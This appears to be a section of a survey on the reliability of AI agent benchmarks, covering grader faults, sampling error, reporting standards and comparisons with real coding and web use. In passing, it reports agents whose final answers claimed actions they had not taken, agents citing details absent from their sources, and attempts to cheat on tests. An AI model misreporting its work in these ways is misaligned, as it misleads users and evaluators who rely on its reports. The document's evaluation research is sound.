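The harness also saved the grader's actions in the agents' traces as if the agents had taken them. This happened because the grader ran the reference solution in the agent's environment to work out the correct final database. It affected 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence of actions.

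On τ²-bench, Liu examined what happens when a new version of the grader rescores old conversations.

| Tasks | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | The maintainers corrected the grader and announced it | Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | The maintainers revised the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, and models' scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points |
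| Telecom | The software misread the format of four files and left out the customer's tools | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking change was an improvement, but it meant that old and new scores could not be compared. The telecom scores were wrong. The software printed warnings about individual steps but still produced a final score.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the three faults within five weeks and added notes to the leaderboard, but as of early November 2026 they had not recalculated the stored numbers. Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such faults are, though Liu argues convincingly that other agentic benchmarks are built the same way and that few people recheck them.

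### Which differences survive sampling error

Even a perfect harness tests an agent on a limited number of tasks. If an agent completes a share p of N tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

For a score of 80% on 72 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/72), or about 9 percentage points either way. The agent's success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be from 71% to 89%.

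The difference between two scores is more uncertain than either score alone. If the two results are independent and have equal margins of error, the margin of error for the difference is √2 times as large.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Margin on a score of 80% | Margin on the difference between two such scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | 11.1 points | 15.7 points |
| UserSWE | 72 | 9.2 points | 13.1 points |
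| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |

By this standard, chance could explain the order of UserSWE's four leading agents, whose scores span 5.5 points, and Amazon's original lead of 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. The 57-point rise in the best SWE-bench Pro score and the 46-point gap between the top and bottom of HAL's airline leaderboard are both far too large to be due to chance.

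Comparing agents task by task can narrow the margin of error. If two agents get different results on 20% of UserSWE's tasks, the margin on the difference is about 10 points instead of 13.

Leaderboards can also show this uncertainty in their rankings. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* ranks one model above another only if their 95% intervals do not overlap. This rule is strict, since with 72 tasks and scores near 80%, it would require a gap of about 18 points. *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of materials research, resampled its problems 10,000 times and recalculated the ranking each time. GPT-6 Astra came first in 97% of these rankings.

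Repeating runs reduces only part of the error. Devstral-2, another model in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, averaged 63.5% on 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. By the formula above, the margin for one run is about 4.2 points. Removing all the variation between runs would reduce it only to about 3.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the benchmark contains, and reducing that part would require more tasks.

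Repeated runs are much more useful for finding out which of two agents is better on a fixed set of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ points, evaluators need about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

runs of each agent, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With Bjarnason and colleagues' median of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

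A judge model adds variation of its own, which evaluators can measure by having it grade the same trace twice. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) did this for ten measures of how agents conduct research. On one measure, two gradings of the same trace differed by 0.04 on average, while two separate runs differed by 0.12, so most of the variation between runs came from the agent. On another, the figures were 0.13 and 0.11, so the judge's inconsistency could account for all the variation between runs.

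Statistical tests would not have revealed HAL's grading fault, and more runs would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. The 13-point gap was already unlikely to be due to chance, because the Generalist's results came from about 530 conversations and it trailed with eight of the nine models.

### What a report must state

To repeat a test, another team needs more than the names of the model and the benchmark. A report should give:

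- **The model:** its exact version and settings, the provider, and the programming interface.
- **The scaffold:** its version and any changes to it. Popular coding scaffolds release more than two versions a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite.
- **The limits:** the number of steps, the time, the length of replies and the internet access allowed. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the maintainers' fix. Step limits can also change a comparison, since *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the gains from one kind of training shrank or reversed under tight limits.
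- **The computer:** the memory and processing power guaranteed to each task, and the level at which the system stops it. Anthropic recommends setting the second higher than the first, so that a brief spike does not end the run.
- **The benchmark:** the versions of the tasks, harness and grader, and of any model that plays the user or acts as judge.
- **The count:** how many tasks the agent attempted, how many runs reached the grader, and how the evaluators treated crashes and cheating. Wu and colleagues discount a score only when the behaviour they flagged changed the verdict, so a blocked attempt to cheat does not affect it.
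- **The result:** the number of runs, the average with its margin of error, and pass^k with the value of k if users need consistency.
- **The cost:** the total after removing duplicate records of the same call.

Leaving out tasks can change a benchmark score as much as switching to a new model. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that its evaluations use 484 of the 500 tasks. An agent that solves 80% of those 484 would score between 77.4% and 80.6% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 16. Epoch AI also reports that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so higher scores after that may not come from better models.

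When maintainers change a grader, they should publish the old and new scores side by side, as τ²-bench's maintainers did for the banking tasks, or keep results from different versions separate. τ²-bench now shows results from version 2.0 on a separate tab from earlier ones. Maintainers should also list known faults in the dataset itself. Liu recommends this because anyone who downloaded HAL's traces before October 2026 has no warning about the grader's actions in them.

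## Comparison with real use

An accurate, repeatable score can still be a poor predictor of how an agent will do in ordinary work. Real users may request different tasks, describe them less clearly, or judge the results by a different standard. The best evidence comes from programming, where researchers can study logs of real sessions and ask developers whether they would accept an agent's work.

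### How developers work with coding agents

Wu and colleagues analysed 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant to model UserSWE's simulated developer. In 52.98% of the 13,530 sessions that changed code, the developer opened with a clear symptom and no view of its cause. In only 19.03%, the developer opened with a clear symptom and a correct view of the cause, and in 0.72%, the developer stayed clear and correct for five turns in a row on the same issue.

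The 0.72% figure makes developers look more erratic than they are, because most sessions end before five turns. Among sessions that lasted five turns, the share was 2.81%, which suggests that only about a quarter of sessions got that far (0.72 / 2.81). A clear, correct request may also lead to a quick fix, which would leave the less informed users in the longer sessions. Even so, a simulated user who is always clear and correct represents a small minority of these developers.

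*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories and used language models to label them. The most common specific request was to explain existing code, at 18.2% of prompts. Debugging and writing new code, the main subjects of coding benchmarks, made up 12.1% each. The median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 20 seconds.

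In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in 50.2% of turns, while the agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3%. Pushback includes supplying a missing detail, so it does not always mean that the agent made a mistake. The sessions usually ended reasonably well. A model judge rated 87.5% of all sessions at 50 or more out of 100, and human ratings of 100 sessions gave a similar result. Developers therefore seem to get useful work from agents after much correction. A benchmark that grades one uncorrected attempt does not measure the eventual success or the effort needed to reach it.

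Only 59.4% of the lines the agents wrote ended up in a commit (a saved version of the code), and users deleted most of the rest. In a manual check of 100 deletions, the deleted code did not reappear in any form in 92 cases.

### Whose sessions the logs contain

Wu and colleagues work at Tencent and took their sessions from an internal assistant, so the users are probably all Tencent employees. SWE-chat covers open-source developers who installed a logging tool called Entire and agreed to publish the results. About 16% of its sessions come from Entire's own repository, and none come from private company code.

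Larger collections have similar limits. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses 20,574 sessions, but 5,785 of them come from SWE-chat and the rest from another tool whose users keep their chat histories in public repositories. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) uses more varied sources, with one benchmark built from SWE-chat and another from engineers' internal development records.

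Some of the worst sessions are missing from SWE-chat because the tool publishes a log only when the user commits something. The average success rating for published sessions was 73.2. If unpublished sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work made up 20% of the total, and each deserved a zero, the overall average would be 58.6.

The logs also show that a simulated user based on the most common type of real user can still represent only a minority of sessions. Raghavendra and colleagues based SWE-INTERACT's terse developer on the "expert nitpicker", the most common type in SWE-chat, who has a stable goal and keeps correcting details. They chose the setting known as vibe coding, in which the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code. In SWE-chat's September 2026 release, nitpickers account for 36.7% of vibe-coding sessions.

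### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what code enters a project. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

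METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. The maintainers reviewed each patch as they would a real contribution, except that they ignored missing tests and could not run the project's usual automatic checks. They then either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

They accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Before this adjustment, acceptance by maintainers was 34.9 percentage points below the test score on average, and afterwards it was 24.2 points below. If A is the average test score, the two gaps imply

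(A − 34.9)/0.68 = A − 24.2

which gives an A of about 58%. The maintainers would then have accepted patches for about 23% of the tasks, or 33% after the adjustment. Put another way, they accepted about four in ten of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with nearly seven in ten human patches. METR's own summary is that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

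METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, which means the tests were too weak. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Passing these working patches is not a grading error if the score is meant to show whether an agent can fix bugs, but their flaws matter a great deal to a manager who wants to know how much work the agent will save. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many patches went from failing the tests to having only quality problems. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

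The size of the gap is uncertain. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals do not account for. Across that range, the adjusted gap would run from about 16 to 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, where a single maintainer reviewed all the patches.

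METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check, maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for 1 of 27 issues. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%, but even then an adjusted gap of about 12 points would remain.

The study's largest limitation is that each agent got one attempt and no feedback. Human contributors routinely revise their work after a maintainer requests changes, and METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of this. The study is good evidence that first drafts from 2024 and 2025 models were less ready to use than their scores implied. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems, and newer models may have fewer of them.

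### Web agents on live sites

In early 2025, some developers reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses 15 live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues then tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. At least two people judged every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four completed between 28% and 31%.

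WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web both used live sites, so the drop in scores must have come from something else. One cause was that WebVoyager's tasks were easier. A simple agent that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample from WebVoyager but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's judge also received the agents' final answers, which sometimes described things the agents had not done, so it passed some failed runs.

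The retest was harder than real use in that agents had to start on a specified site and could not use Google, a restriction that few users would impose. But Xue and colleagues also made the retest easier by leaving out sites that block automated visitors, which an agent on the open web would have to deal with.

Those scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, but scores from different judges are not directly comparable. Xue and colleagues found that Operator's success rate was 71.8% with a GPT-4o judge and 58.3% with an o4-mini judge grading the same runs. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, which collects published results, gives a similar warning, and OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* lists human and automatic evaluations separately. Different judges could explain part of the rise since Operator, but probably not most of it.

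Agents do much worse when their work must be complete and well supported. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 23 combinations of model, scaffold and settings on 77 everyday tasks on the live web, such as comparing products, planning trips and preparing documents. Each task allows many different answers. A judge model scores each part of the work from 1 to 5, using the results of automatic checks and the web pages the agent cited. To pass, the work needs an overall score of at least 85% and no part below 3.

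Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 54.55%, and 32.30% of all runs passed. With 77 tasks, the margin of error on the top score is about 11 points. In one task, a user who planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it out for short stays wanted a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but did not check whether local rules allowed such rentals. The leading agents' most common research error was adding details that were not on the page they cited.

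Among four of the strongest combinations, 57% of the parts fell short of full marks, but 72% of those scored 4 out of 5. A user could probably fix many of these with one more message, but the test did not include one.

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) reports even lower results for somewhat older models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When agents had to turn live web research into documents, spreadsheets and slides, most methods almost never succeeded fully. These results are compatible with GPT-5.4's 92.8%, because finding and operating the right page is only the first part of such a job.

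When tasks use live sites, the time of grading also affects scores. Huang and colleagues saved one set of finished work and graded it again later. Its average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days, because prices and other details on the cited pages had changed. Scores for new runs did not show this decline. A designer who grades live-web tasks weeks late will therefore underestimate the agent. Dong and colleagues recommend timestamping each live-web task and logging the sources the agent retrieved.

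### When benchmarks underestimate agents

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what agents do in practice, because they favour tasks that designers can specify precisely and grade automatically. There is little direct evidence that agents do better with real users than on benchmarks, but much better evidence that particular features of benchmarks lower scores.

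One difference between benchmarks and real use is the budget. On EverydayBench, GPT-6 Sol passed 29.87% of tasks at its lowest reasoning effort and 45.45% at its highest, which cost about five times as much. A user with an important task might pay for the highest setting, and a score from the lowest would then be a poor guide to the results they would get. More effort did not always help, though, as the second-highest setting did slightly worse than the one below it.

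Scaffolds can also hide an agent's ability. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*'s tests, GPT-5 scored 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web, well below Operator's score from months earlier. GPT-5 ran in SeeAct, a simple scaffold from early 2024, but the use of a different judge may also account for part of the gap. *WebFovea* (2026) examines one way a scaffold can hide ability, in which the model chooses the right action but the software that carries it out clicks in the wrong place.

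Comparisons of scaffolds need equal settings. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-6 Sol passed 38.96% of tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, and 32.47% in Qwen Code, but Codex ran at high effort and Qwen Code at medium. At medium effort, the model passed only 28.57% in Codex, which reverses the order, though by only three tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort, pass rates in three other scaffolds ranged from 12.99% to 22.08%.

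Strict grading rules also lower benchmark scores. Xue and colleagues reprint expert verdicts on four models' runs in WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++. In all 11 comparisons, the success rate was lower under the official rules than in the experts' judgment. The largest gap was for Claude 3.7 on WebArena, where 55.1% of runs succeeded according to the experts and 30.8% under the rules.

The same body of expert verdicts makes it possible to estimate the net effect of wrong passes and wrong failures. According to Wu and colleagues, the rules recognised 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. Xue and colleagues report that 83.8% of the runs the rules passed were real successes. For every 100 real successes, the rules would therefore pass

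55.9/0.838 ≈ 67 runs

of which about 11 were really failures. The official score was thus about a third too low overall, even though some of its passes were undeserved. These runs date from 2025 or earlier, and designers have since repaired some of the graders.

A different approach is to give an agent one long, real task with a generous budget and have people study the whole attempt. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes a project called CRUX that plans to do this regularly. Its first task was to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which involves steps that coding benchmarks leave out, such as signing the app. One success can give early warning of an ability that is still too expensive for most users, but it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed.

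### Why session logs leave causes mixed

Real sessions involve actual users, tasks and consequences, but these change together, which makes it hard to tell what caused a trend. Between SWE-chat's April and September 2026 releases, the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The increase may be due to better models or to the different people, projects and tools in the newer sessions. The number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%.

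Comparisons within one release have the same problem. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in vibe-coding sessions and 55.9% when they wrote part of the code themselves. The agent may have done better work in the vibe-coding sessions, or users may have checked it less carefully. Vibe-coded changes also introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. However, people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects.

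As agents improve, users also give them harder work, so the success rate in the logs could stay level while ability rises. A benchmark with fixed tasks avoids this problem. METR's study avoids it too, because it compares test results with maintainers' judgments of the same patches, so the gap between them must come from the difference in standards.

A company with enough users could get some of both advantages by randomly assigning incoming requests to several agents and keeping every session, including abandoned ones. It could then check whether the agents ranked in the same order as on a benchmark, and how far each agent's success rate with users differed from its benchmark score.
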